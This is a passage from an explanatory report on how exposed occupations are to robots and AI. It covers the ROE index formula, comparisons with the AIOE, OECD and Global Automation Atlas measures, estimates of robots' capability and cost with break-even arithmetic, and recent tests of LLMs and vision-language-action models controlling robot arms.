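Rₐ = X₁ₐ + X₂ₐ + … + X₁₆ₐ

The next takes a weighted average of these totals for each occupation:

raw ROE = Σ [Rₐ × (IMₒₐ / 5) × (LVₒₐ / 7)] / Σ [(IMₒₐ / 5) × (LVₒₐ / 7)]

The last puts the result on a common scale:

ROE = (raw ROE − μ) / σ

The symbols have these meanings:

- **a** is an ability, such as manual dexterity, and **o** is an occupation. Both sums run over all 52 abilities.
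- **X₁ₐ to X₁₆ₐ** are the average ratings of the 16 capabilities for ability *a*, divided by 4 so that they run from 0 to 1.
- **Rₐ** is the ability's total relatedness to robotics, which could be anything from 0 to 16.
- **IMₒₐ** is O*NET's rating of how important the ability is in the occupation, from 1 to 5.
- **LVₒₐ** is O*NET's rating of the level of the ability that the occupation needs, from 0 to 7.
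- **μ** and **σ** are the mean and standard deviation of raw ROE across the 774 occupations.

### A truck driver and a lawyer

The example below uses three abilities to show how the formula distinguishes between two jobs. The Rₐ values are real, but the importance and level ratings are invented.

| Ability | Rₐ | Truck driver: IM, LV | Truck driver's weight | Lawyer: IM, LV | Lawyer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
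| Spatial orientation | 11.75 | 4, 3.5 | 0.40 | 1, 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Control precision | 7.39 | 4, 3.5 | 0.40 | 1, 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Written comprehension | 1.06 | 2.5, 2.8 | 0.20 | 5, 5.6 | 0.80 |

Each weight is (IM / 5) × (LV / 7), so the driver's weight for spatial orientation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The raw scores are then:

truck driver = (11.75 × 0.40 + 7.39 × 0.40 + 1.06 × 0.20) / 1.00 = 7.87

lawyer = (11.75 × 0.02 + 7.39 × 0.02 + 1.06 × 0.80) / 0.84 = 1.47

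If the mean across all occupations were 5 and the standard deviation 2, the driver's ROE would be about 1.4 and the lawyer's about −1.8.

The formula takes an average, so a job doesn't score higher for being more demanding overall. Doubling all of the driver's weights would leave the score at 7.87. The score depends on the mix of abilities, and the lawyer's score is low because nearly all the weight falls on reading.

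Rₐ reflects how many robot capabilities involve an ability, not how well robots perform it. Static strength, the ability to lift, push or carry, has an Rₐ of only 3.51 and stamina has 2.08, while deductive reasoning has 5.75. Forklifts have lifted more than people can for decades, but strength adds little to a job's ROE because few of the 16 capabilities have much to do with it. ROE is therefore a poor guide to which physical tasks machines can do easily.

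### Which jobs score high

ROE runs from −2.38 to 2.11. Pile-driver operators rank first, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. Industrial truck and tractor operators, who include forklift drivers, rank sixth, and heavy truck drivers rank seventh. Bus drivers are also in the top 20. Eighteen of the 20 lowest-ranked occupations are university and college teachers of various subjects, and the other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sales workers.

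Drivers, whom the LLM indices had moved down the ranking, are thus back near the top.

To compare ROE with AIOE, Sartor and colleagues used the 682 occupations whose codes match in both indices and averaged the scores within 22 job families. They used a version of AIOE that measures exposure to language models. In both columns below, 0 is the average occupation's score.

| Job family | ROE | AIOE |
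|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
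| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

The two rankings are almost opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across the 22 job families. Construction is the family most exposed to robots and least exposed to AI software. The pattern is weaker in the middle of the table. Care jobs are about average for robots and somewhat below average for AI, so low exposure to one technology does not always mean high exposure to the other.

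Exposure to robots is higher in jobs that pay less and require less education. When Sartor and colleagues sort occupations by median wage into 20 equal groups, the average ROE is 0.23 in the lowest-paid group and −0.65 in the highest-paid. When they sort by required education, the average falls further, from 0.85 to −1.22. The rank correlation is −0.42 with wages and −0.71 with education. The correlation with wages may be weaker partly because some jobs with a lot of physical control pay well, such as airline pilot, which ranks 14th on ROE. Occupations with few women also score much higher than those with many.

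These gradients run in the same direction as Frey and Osborne's, so the later finding that exposure rises with pay does not apply to machines that move things.

### Industries and counties

Sartor and colleagues extend the index to 250 industries by averaging the ROE of each industry's occupations, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. If 60 percent of a haulage firm's staff were drivers with an ROE of 1.9 and the rest were clerks with −0.7, the average would be 0.6 × 1.9 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.86. The researchers standardise these averages to get Robotics Industry Exposure (RIE), then average RIE across each county's industries to get Robotics Geographic Exposure (RGE).

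Logging ranks first among industries for exposure to robotics, and truck transportation ranks second. Couriers and express delivery rank 15th, warehousing and storage 20th, and legal services last. About 18 percent of US workers are in industries highly exposed to robotics, compared with 43 percent for AI. The share for robotics is 24 percent in Kentucky and 23 percent in Indiana, but 12 percent in New York State and 7 percent in the District of Columbia. In New York City, 58 percent of workers are in industries highly exposed to AI, and 62 percent are in industries with low exposure to robotics.

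An industry is "highly exposed" here if it scores more than half a standard deviation above the average industry, and that average gives every industry equal weight regardless of size. The share of workers in highly exposed industries therefore depends mostly on where the big employers fall. Schools and hospitals employ millions of people and score low for robotics, which keeps the robotics figure down. The 18 and 43 percent figures reflect how workers are spread across industries, so comparing them does not show that AI software can do more of the economy's work than robots can. Neither figure would change if every robot became twice as capable.

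### What the scores leave out

Sartor and colleagues describe ROE as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, if physical AI delivers on its promise. They state that it does not account for whether robots are ready, what they cost, whether rules allow them or whether firms adopt them. It also does not distinguish robots that replace workers from robots that help them.

They also say that ROE ranks occupations but does not measure their absolute level of exposure, which limits what "upper bound" can mean. A score of 1.01 for transportation and material moving does not set a maximum percentage of that work that robots could do. The average occupation scores 0 by construction, whether robots can do almost nothing or almost everything. For the same reason, an updated ROE could show that one job had become more exposed relative to another, but it could not show that robots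 had improved.

A small survey supports the advice to use only the ranking. Seven people rated 50 of the 832 pairs without seeing the model's scores. Their ratings put the pairs in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but were higher than the model's for 82 percent of the pairs. Seven raters are too few to be conclusive, but a second check with a different LLM gave a consistent result. Qwen3-14B's ratings of individual pairs correlated with the original ratings at 0.81, and the occupation scores built from them correlated at 0.98.

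The formula also adds up capabilities as if each were useful without the others. A robot that carries a parcel to a flat has to hold the parcel, climb the stairs and find the right door. If it can do only two of these, it can't deliver the parcel, but the formula still counts those two. ROE may therefore overstate the effect of partial progress on jobs that combine many physical skills.

The ranking is especially sensitive to manipulation. Removing all four manipulation capabilities moves the average occupation by 11.6 percentile points, compared with at most 2.5 points for removing any single capability, and 36 percent of the occupations in the top tenth drop out of it. Manipulation was one of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks, so much of the ranking depends on an ability that robots have historically lacked. This caveat presumably matters more for hand sewers than for truck drivers, who handle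 objects less.

Measured performance gives some support to the AIOE side of the comparison. Sartor and colleagues multiplied the share of each job family's tasks on which an LLM might save time by the acceptance rate that Mertens and colleagues found among workers. The result ranges from 12 percent of tasks in construction to 52 percent in computer and mathematical jobs, and its ranking of the 22 families correlates with AIOE's at 0.91. ROE has not been similarly compared with workers' judgments of robots' work.

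### Patents, capability gaps and country conditions

Michael Webb's older robot index measures how much the text of robot patents overlaps with O*NET's task descriptions, rather than relying on people's judgments of relatedness. If many patents describe machines that move pallets, for example, a job whose task list includes moving pallets gets a higher score.

Patents record what inventors have worked on, which ties the measure to real technology but also makes it backward-looking. Sartor and colleagues argue that it reflects the industrial robots of past decades, which were mostly programmed for repetitive factory work. Even so, Webb's scores rank occupations fairly similarly to ROE, which is based on hoped-for capabilities instead of old patents. The rank correlation between the two is 0.79 across 332 occupations.

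*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) instead combines cognitive, social and physical capabilities in a single index of how far AI still falls short of what each job needs. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the index has nine domains. Six, including language, creativity and memory, cover thinking and dealing with people, and the other three are vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence.

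Each domain has a five-level scale, and the top level means AI fully matches humans. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, the OECD put language models such as GPT-4o at level 3 for language and AI at level 2 for both manipulation and robotic intelligence. If a job needed level 3 in language and level 4 in manipulation, AI would meet the language requirement but fall two levels short on manipulation. Jobs with a smaller total gap are more exposed.

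InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives the totals for several groups of occupations:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The OECD ranking mainly separates simpler work, which is more exposed, from more demanding work, whether physical or cognitive. Office clerks are the most exposed, followed by factory workers. Firefighters are among the least exposed because their work combines judgement with physical skill in unpredictable places. Lawyers are also among the least exposed, whereas on AIOE legal work is the second most exposed of the 22 job families. The results differ because AIOE measures whether AI is related to a lawyer's abilities, while the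 OECD measures whether AI reaches the level of judgement and social understanding that the job demands.

However, a job's total gap can obscure a shortfall in one essential skill. Suppose a packing job needs level 4 manipulation, robots are at level 2, and AI meets every other requirement. The total gap is 2, about the average for production work, but a robot might not be able to pack a single box reliably. An office job with a one-level gap in each of two cognitive domains would have the same total, and software might already do most of it. Production's low average may therefore partly reflect modest demands for language and social skill, which makes it weaker evidence that robots are close to doing the physical work.

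The OECD's ratings also go out of date quickly. *InvestmentNews* reports that if AI advanced by one level in the cognitive domains, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work to computing, business and finance. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so some of this has probably happened already.

Unlike ROE and the OECD's gap index, *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) considers the conditions in which people do the work. It uses an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries. The first version came out in May 2026 and a revised one in October.

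The model gave each task a level from 0 to 3. A task counts as exposed at level 2 or 3, where current technology could take over at least a meaningful part of it at sufficient quality, reliability and effective cost. This is a stricter test than ROE's, which assumes capable robots and ignores cost. The model also recorded the main way technology would do the task. One of the five options, "physical execution", covers robots and other machinery for tasks such as warehouse picking and assembly. A separate label shows whether modern AI is central to the method.

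The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. Physical execution accounts for roughly 5 percent of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and 25 percent in high-income ones. For example, if half of a high-income country's tasks were exposed, about one in eight of all its tasks would be exposed to robots or other machinery.

The same task can also be exposed in one country but not in another. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of tasks count as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries. Rankings based on US data, such as ROE, may therefore be unreliable for poorer countries.

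The Atlas supports the view that physical work is exposed to automation, but it complicates the claim that physical work is exposed to AI. Garg and colleagues find that AI is less often central to physical execution than to tasks such as translating, predicting or planning. Some of the physical automation that is feasible today uses conventional machinery, such as a conveyor belt that replaces carrying in a warehouse, and is not evidence that AI can do the same task.

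The Atlas's scores for physical execution in manufacturing are higher in countries where more firms use industrial robots (across 23 European countries) and where factories have more robots per worker (across 19 countries). These comparisons support its differences between countries more than its scores for particular jobs. Individual labels are also uncertain. A second AI model's labels matched the first's on whether a task was exposed only 75.1 percent of the time, although they were within one level for 95.0 percent of tasks.

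### Does ROE only relabel manual work?

Rai objected that AIOE mostly measures how cognitive a job is. ROE is open to a similar objection, that it mostly measures how physical a job is, and Sartor and colleagues themselves provide the evidence. They built a crude version of the index that uses no information about robots. It scores each of O*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities, such as strength and dexterity, as 1 and every other ability as 0. The rest of the formula stays the same.

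The crude index and ROE have a rank correlation of 0.93 across the 774 occupations, so they share about 86 percent of their variation in rank. The 78 documents, 16 capabilities and 16,640 LLM ratings change the order only modestly. Sartor and colleagues accept that O*NET's ability profiles largely determine the ranking. This is also why replacing the LLM or dropping a capability makes so little difference, so the ranking's stability is weak evidence that the ratings are right.

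The robot ratings do affect some jobs' scores. Spatial orientation has the highest Rₐ of any ability, although O*NET classes it as cognitive, so airline pilots and air traffic controllers score higher on ROE than on the crude index. Dancers and fitness trainers score lower because their work relies on strength and stamina. These differences seem sensible, at least for pilots, because a machine might fly a plane without a humanlike body.

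The objection matters more for the comparison with AIOE. Both indices average over the same O*NET abilities, so a job that puts more weight on physical abilities must put less on the others. If a robot index gave 1 to every physical ability and 0 to the rest, and an AI index did the opposite, a job with 70 percent of its weight on physical abilities would score 0.7 on the robot index and 0.3 on the AI index. The correlation between the indices would be exactly −1, but it would follow from the arithmetic and would not be evidence about robots or AI. The real figure of −0.93 across job families is close to what this arithmetic would produce, so it is weak evidence that robots and AI affect different jobs.

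As with the LLM indices, an accurate measure should separate manual work from desk work, so the correlations alone do not discredit ROE. Ranking manual jobs correctly is a harder test for ROE.

There is little evidence that ROE can rank manual jobs against one another. Its correlation with Webb's patent measure is reassuring, because Webb's measure is based on descriptions of tasks rather than abilities. But any two robot measures that put roofers above accountants will largely agree, even if they disagree completely about roofers and truck drivers. ROE also differs sharply in places from an Anthropic index of what robots have demonstrated. Dentists, for example, have a high ROE but score near zero on that index. ROE places hand sewers four ranks above heavy-truck drivers, but that ordering deserves very little weight because ROE doesn't measure whether robots can yet handle limp cloth or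 drive on a motorway.

ROE shows that manual jobs' low exposure scores depend heavily on which technologies are listed, because nearly the same method gives these jobs high scores once robots are included. The low scores are therefore not good evidence that only cognitive jobs are exposed. However, ROE doesn't establish that manual jobs are exposed too, because it assumes robots that may not exist yet.

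## What robots can do today and what they cost

ROE assumed that robots were capable and did not account for their price. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, estimates that existing robots can do about three-quarters of the physical work in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

### Four levels of capability

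Legate-Yang and Massenkoff define robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. This definition includes driverless vehicles and presumably also older machines that use little modern AI, so exposure to robots in this study is not always exposure to AI.

Claude, Anthropic's own LLM, assessed about 19,000 tasks from about 900 occupations. The scale has four levels, which depend on where a robot could do the task:

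1. No existing robot can do it, even in highly controlled surroundings.
2. A robot can do it in a space built for robots, such as a factory assembly line.
3. A robot can do it in an orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse.
4. A robot can do it in an unstructured setting, such as a street.

Physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working hours, and robots can do 74 percent of that physical work under some conditions, Choi (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* for the South Korean news site iNews24. That is 34 percent of all working hours (0.46 × 0.74). The researchers Choi cites weighted the tasks by the time they take and the number of people who do them.

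Only about 1 percent of all hours reach the top level. For nearly all the rest of the 34 percent, an employer would first need a workplace that suits the robot. A factory may already have one, but a plumber can't rebuild each customer's bathroom to suit a robot, so a robot that could fit pipes on an assembly line would be of little use to a plumbing firm.

Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed. Robots can do 97 percent of the work in packing jobs, for example. Nursing and general repair have low exposure because they require delicate handwork and, in nursing, direct contact with patients. This result is more useful than ROE's high scores for manual jobs in general because it separates the manual jobs that today's robots can largely do from those they can't.

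The workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. ROE shows the same pattern for pay and education, but Anthropic's finding is based on existing robots.

About 80 percent of working time is exposed to robots or LLMs, and robots can do some work that LLMs cannot. Physical tasks that no robot can do take about 12 percent of all hours (0.46 × 0.26). If LLMs can't help with those tasks either, the other 8 percent of unexposed time must be non-physical work. Anthropic describes much of what remains as highly interpersonal. On this estimate, more of the unexposed work is physical than non-physical, but neither kind is a large part of the economy.

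Another estimate is much lower. In November 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that robots could automate 13 percent of US work hours and AI agents 44 percent, according to an article reposted by Eagle Forum. Definitions do not obviously explain the difference, because McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* uses "robots" for all machines that can automate physical work, which is at least as broad as Anthropic's definition. The 13 percent also assumes that companies redesign their work around the machines. The two groups may disagree about how much robots can do, so the 34 percent is best treated as one estimate from a wide range. Even 13 percent contradicts the claim that only cognitive work is exposed, if "exposed" means that a machine could do it.

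There is more agreement about which jobs will be automated first. According to CBS News, the advisory firm Oxford Economics assessed more than 800 occupations and found that transport and logistics had the highest potential for automation, excluding agriculture, which is small and already highly automated. Nico Palesch, an economist at the firm, said concern about white-collar jobs had drawn attention away from the possible effects of robots on truck driving and warehouse work.

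### Why so little of this work is cheaper to automate

Anthropic's cost estimate includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, according to Nakamura (2026) in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, an article for the Japanese outlet WirelessWire News. The researchers compared the yearly total with the cost of paying people to do the same amount of work. A task is cost-competitive if the robot's total is no higher.

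Robots pass that test for 0.3 percent of all working time, which is less than 1 percent of the hours of work they can do. In a workforce of 150 million, that is the work of about 450,000 people.

A robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a human welder also lines up heavy parts, climbs ladders, gets into awkward places and checks the finished joint. Automating each of these tasks requires more equipment. Choi reports that automating them along with the welding would cost about five times as much as a person.

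An employer could buy only the welding robot and keep a person for everything else. This may save money in a factory that makes the same joint all day, because the welding alone fills a worker's shift. In a repair shop, the robot would stand idle while the welder moved parts around.

Economists had already found a similar gap between what AI could do and what was worth automating when they studied a simpler technology, computer vision, which is software that interprets images. *Beyond AI exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated that only 23 percent of the wages paid for tasks that vision systems could do went to tasks worth automating at the costs of the time. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that took over all the checking would save about $14,000 a year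 (5 × 48,000 × 0.06), less than it would cost to build and run.

The bakery is too small to justify the cost of developing the software, but a chain with a thousand bakeries could spread that cost over all of them. Robots benefit less from scale because each site needs its own machine and someone to install and maintain it. This may partly explain why the cost-competitive share is so much lower for robots, although the two studies use methods too different for a close comparison.

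Later work on vision shows that costs can vary widely even for the visual part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) classifies more than 420 O*NET tasks by the number of visual judgements each requires and the number of possible answers to each judgement. One task might need 20 judgements with two possible answers, such as "working" or "not working". A zoologist identifying animals makes only one kind of judgement, but may have to choose among 500 species. The researchers then count only the share of working time that depends on looking. This would greatly affect the result for a shop worker removing damaged goods, because a camera might spot a crushed box but somebody would still have to take it off the shelf.

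Buyers of physical robots must also pay for integration, which means fitting the machine into an existing workplace. This can include grippers, safety barriers, programming and changes to the work before and after the robot's step. Berger and Armstrong (2022), in *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots*, list integration among the reasons so few smaller American manufacturers had robots. The obstacles remain even for collaborative robots, or cobots, which are designed to work beside people. Lin, in *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace*, describes a shortage of people who can reconfigure and troubleshoot cobots, and cites earlier research in which managers struggled to make a business case for buying them.

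A firm that makes one product for years can spread the cost of integrating a robot over millions of items, while a firm that changes products every week may have to pay part of that cost again with each change. The same robot arm can therefore be worth buying in one factory but not in another, and a single national estimate for each task can't reflect that variation.

### A break-even sum for three jobs

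A robot breaks even when

H + S ≤ W

where W is the yearly cost of employing a person, H is the yearly cost of the robot and its installation, spread over the years it lasts, and S is the yearly cost of supervision, maintenance and power. Both H and S must be for the same amount of work as the person does.

The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. Anthropic's study finds that robotic packing is cost-competitive, but the dollar amounts are not from it.

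| Yearly cost | Packer | Dishwasher | Taxi driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employing a person (W) | $40,000 | $36,000 | $40,000 |
| Robot and installation (H) | $20,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Supervision, maintenance and power (S) | $15,000 | $16,000 | $45,000 |
| **Robot's total (H + S)** | **$35,000** | **$56,000** | **$75,000** |
| **Robot's total ÷ W** | **0.88** | **1.56** | **1.88** |

For the taxi, H covers only the sensors, computers and their installation, because the company needs a car either way.

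The packing robot already saves money. The dishwashing robot would too if H fell by half, to $20,000. The driverless taxi would not save money however cheap its sensors became, because S alone is more than the driver costs. The company would first have to cut supervision costs, for example by having each remote worker look after more cars. If that brought S down to $30,000, the taxi would break even once H fell by two-thirds, to $10,000.

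These results also depend on how many hours the machine works. A small restaurant that needs someone to wash dishes for only half the day would save $18,000 in wages instead of $36,000, but the robot would cost almost as much to buy and install as one that works all day. If a warehouse runs two shifts and one robot can replace a packer on each, H falls from $20,000 to $10,000 per worker.

A low wage also protects a job from automation, all else being equal. If the packer cost $30,000 a year instead of $40,000, the same robot would cost more than it saved. This works against the greater exposure of lower-paid jobs, where robots can do more of the work.

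### How quickly the sums could change

Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year, according to Choi. Anthropic estimates that if this continues, robots will be cost-competitive for 10 percent of job tasks in about 40 years. Robots would therefore have to become about 70 percent cheaper to reach that 10 percent (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30).

Faster price falls would bring that date much closer. The time needed for a price to fall to a fraction *f* of its present level, at a yearly rate of decline *d*, is

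years = ln(f) / ln(1 − d)

The table applies this formula to the invented dishwasher and taxi and to two of Anthropic's results. The first is that robots would be cost-competitive for 0.8 percent of working hours if their prices fell by 20 percent, and the second is the 10 percent mark. Only the 40-year figure is Anthropic's own. The others are simple arithmetic, not forecasts.

| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years to 0.8% of hours | Years to 10% of tasks | Dishwasher breaks even | Taxi breaks even, with cheaper supervision |
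|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 40 | 23 | 36 |
| 10% | 2 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

At 3 percent, robots would take 40 years to become cheaper than people for a tenth of the economy's tasks, and a 25-year-old packer or driver might retire before then. At 10 percent, they would take 12 years, and the same worker would still be under 40.

There are decent reasons to expect robot prices to fall faster than they have in the past. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, and physical AI, if it works, would allow longer production runs and less programming at each site. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also ran a version of their estimate with faster progress. But a fall of 20 percent a year would be a drastic break with the record, making robots almost 90 percent cheaper after a decade.

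Supervision and integration are mostly human labour, so they won't necessarily get cheaper as the hardware does. The full welding system costs five times as much as a human welder. If all its costs fell by 10 percent a year, it would match the welder's pay in about 15 years. If a tenth of its present cost were supervision that never got cheaper, it would take about 21 years. If supervision were a fifth of the present cost, it alone would equal the welder's pay, and the system could never become cheaper than the welder.

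Anthropic's calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, but rising wages would bring break-even sooner. If wages rose by 1 percent a year relative to other prices while robots got 3 percent cheaper each year, break-even would take about 30 years instead of 40. Employers can also redesign jobs to suit the machines, as they did when they laid out warehouses for mobile robots. That could bring break-even sooner even without any change in price.

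Capability has been improving slowly too. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't do. If that pace held for another 40 years, the share of physical work robots could do would rise from 74 percent to about 88 percent. On past trends, cost would remain a much bigger obstacle than capability for most physical work. The main exceptions are jobs such as nursing and repair, where cheaper robots wouldn't help because they couldn't do the work.

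Employers may not use a robot even if it costs less than a human worker. Anthropic lists regulation and people's preferences as further barriers. For example, a city could refuse to license driverless taxis that cost less than human drivers, and some diners would rather be served by a waiter than a robot.

### Fifty years of wages and employment

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in occupations with greater exposure to robots than in other occupations.

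This result counts against the idea that physical work has been safe, but it does not show that robots caused the declines. Workers in the exposed jobs are more likely to be men with less education and low pay. Among other changes since the 1970s, imports replaced some factory production, unions lost members, and computers raised the demand for educated staff. Any of these could have held down pay in the exposed jobs even without robots.

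Comparing workers who are more exposed to a technology with those who are less exposed is a standard way to separate its effect from other forces, as Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory explained in their March 2026 study of LLMs. The comparison works only if the two groups would have fared alike without the technology, which is unlikely for drivers and lawyers over half a century. Massenkoff and McCrory also noted that studies of industrial robots had reached opposing conclusions about employment.

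The cost estimates seem to make robots an even less likely cause. If robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of tasks today, after decades of falling prices, they probably did little damage when they were more expensive.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the 0.3 percent covers only work that people still do. When a car factory buys robots to weld body panels because they are cheaper, the welders' hours drop out of the data. Firms have had years to automate the tasks where robots clearly save money, so the share not yet automated should be small at any given time. A low figure is therefore compatible with a lot of past automation. It is better read as the share of work that firms could save money by giving to robots but haven't yet.

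### Can an LLM judge robots and their costs?

Much of the study relies on Claude's judgement, and none of its headline figures was measured in a workplace. According to Nakamura, the researchers used Claude to analyse the tasks and to estimate how long they take, whether robots can do them and what the robots would cost. When there was no direct example of a robot doing a task, the capability rating sometimes came from examples of similar work.

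The conclusion that robots are still too expensive for most of the physical work they can do would hold even if Claude had overestimated all their prices by a fairly large margin. If Claude had set every price 25 percent too high, the true prices would be 20 percent lower. By Anthropic's estimate of the effect of such a price cut, the cost-competitive share would then be 0.8 percent, rather than the published 0.3 percent. For the share to reach 10 percent, Claude's prices would have to be more than three times the true ones across the board. The exact figure of 0.3 percent therefore deserves little weight, but the broader conclusion is much safer.

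Random errors could instead make the 0.3 percent too high, because even a low error rate can greatly inflate a rare result. Suppose robots can do 1,000 tasks and are truly cheaper for 10 of them. If Claude wrongly judged robots to be cheaper for 1 percent of the other 990, it would add about 10 false cases and double the total.

The capability result has no comparable margin for error. Robots that can weld one joint may fail at another where the angle is awkward or the metal is dirty, and a rating based on similar work could miss the difference. The gap between Anthropic's 34 percent and McKinsey's 13 percent suggests how much such judgements can vary. A second LLM might catch careless mistakes, but it could make the same errors about robots as the first. A better check is to test real robots on the tasks and count how often they succeed.

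## Controlled tests of robots on physical tasks

Research groups ran many controlled tests of robots on physical tasks in 2025 and 2026, and the results improved quickly. In one test from November 2026, a general-purpose LLM controlling a robot arm succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts at tabletop tasks. The better of two models built for robots succeeded in 49. But the LLM took almost five minutes per task, and most workplaces are harder for a robot than a table of stationary objects.

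### How an AI model controls a robot

The typical test robot is an arm with a two-fingered gripper, and it works in a loop:

1. Cameras beside or above the table and on the robot's wrist take pictures, while sensors in the joints report the arm's position.
2. An AI model receives the pictures and an instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove".
3. The model outputs a movement.
4. Conventional software converts the movement into joint angles, the motors carry it out, and the cameras take new pictures.

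A movement can be as simple as seven numbers for each arm:

movement = (x, y, z, yaw, pitch, roll, g)

Here x, y and z are the position the gripper should move to; yaw, pitch and roll are the direction it should face; and g is how wide it should open.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an AI model trained specifically to turn images and an instruction into movements. Many contain a language model. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the π0.7 model joins a Google language model with four billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to a smaller "action expert" that generates the movements. World-action models are similar but also predict what the cameras will see next.

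Most of these systems rely on sight far more than people do. According to an interview in Scientific American, touch sensors are worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. Some companies instead put a camera close to the robot's rubber fingers, so the model can estimate force from how much the fingers and the object bend.

VLAs learn mainly from demonstrations. A person guides a robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the pictures and movements. In its simplest form, training then adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

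error = Σ (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

The model can also learn by trial and error, with training that reinforces whatever worked. Physical Intelligence used this method in November 2025 to make its π*0.6 model faster and more reliable. Failed attempts are cheap and harmless in simulation, but Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* that simulation may leave out real problems such as sagging arms and cameras that drift out of alignment.

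Robot data are scarcer than text because people write text for their own reasons, while recording a robot's movements requires someone to own a robot and spend time operating it. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recordings of real robots, according to *CodeActionBench* (2026). If each recording lasted 30 seconds, they would total about 11 months. Goldberg's figure for the training data of a large vision-language model was 100,000 years.

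### Robot models in unfamiliar homes

A robot can do well in a familiar room by repeating what it learned there, so tests in new places are more informative. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a vision-language-action model it had tested in homes outside the training data. The founders put its success rate at 50 to 80 percent on tasks such as cleaning a kitchen, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025). Earlier methods needed data from the same rooms and had almost no success elsewhere. The founders wanted 98 to 99 percent before selling to consumers.

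A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) described a model that could combine skills from different tasks. It operated kitchen appliances that were new to it and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data.

A robot's success rate can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In one Physical Intelligence test, a robot succeeded at using an air fryer in only 5 percent of early attempts. After the researchers spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, the same robot and model succeeded in 95 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*. A low score may therefore mean that the researchers explained the task badly, and a high one may depend on expert wording that a shop or warehouse worker wouldn't know to use.

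These are a company's accounts of its own product, and other reports are less favorable. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* describes AI-powered robots that still struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables.

### General-purpose models take over the controls

Until recently, LLMs were poor at steering robots directly. Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several by having them move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks. The best completed 5.5 percent of the tasks, and many completed none. The LLMs did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moved the arm for them, although the pair still did worse overall than the VLA alone.

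Two months later, in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each of 42 simulated tasks in a benchmark called RoboDojo. The model succeeded in 22.5 percent of attempts, while the best of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3 percent. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.9 percent.

Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding what to do. It arranged number blocks to form the largest possible number in 60 percent of attempts, while no specialised model exceeded 5 percent. But it built a tower in only 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best specialised model, and failed every time it tried to insert tubes into a rack. The LLMs also received written descriptions of the tasks and scoring, which the specialised models did not, so Astra's narrow overall lead is weaker evidence than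 the differences between tasks.

Other tests found the same weakness. Astra did far worse than trained robot models on the RoboCasa GR1 benchmark, according to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026). A small trial in *VICTR* (2026) found that Astra planned well but that models trained for the robot were better at carrying out the movements. Combining the two may work better than using either alone. In *Harness VLA* (2026), Astra chose the steps and a vision-language-action (VLA) model performed them. Together they completed 42.5 percent of unfamiliar multi-step household tasks in simulation, compared with 13.8 percent when GPT-5.5 did the planning.

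Leet and colleagues had nine LLMs control a real two-armed robot in six tasks, including stacking bowls, sorting objects and putting the cap on a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models averaged 45 to 48 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks, but they rarely completed a task.

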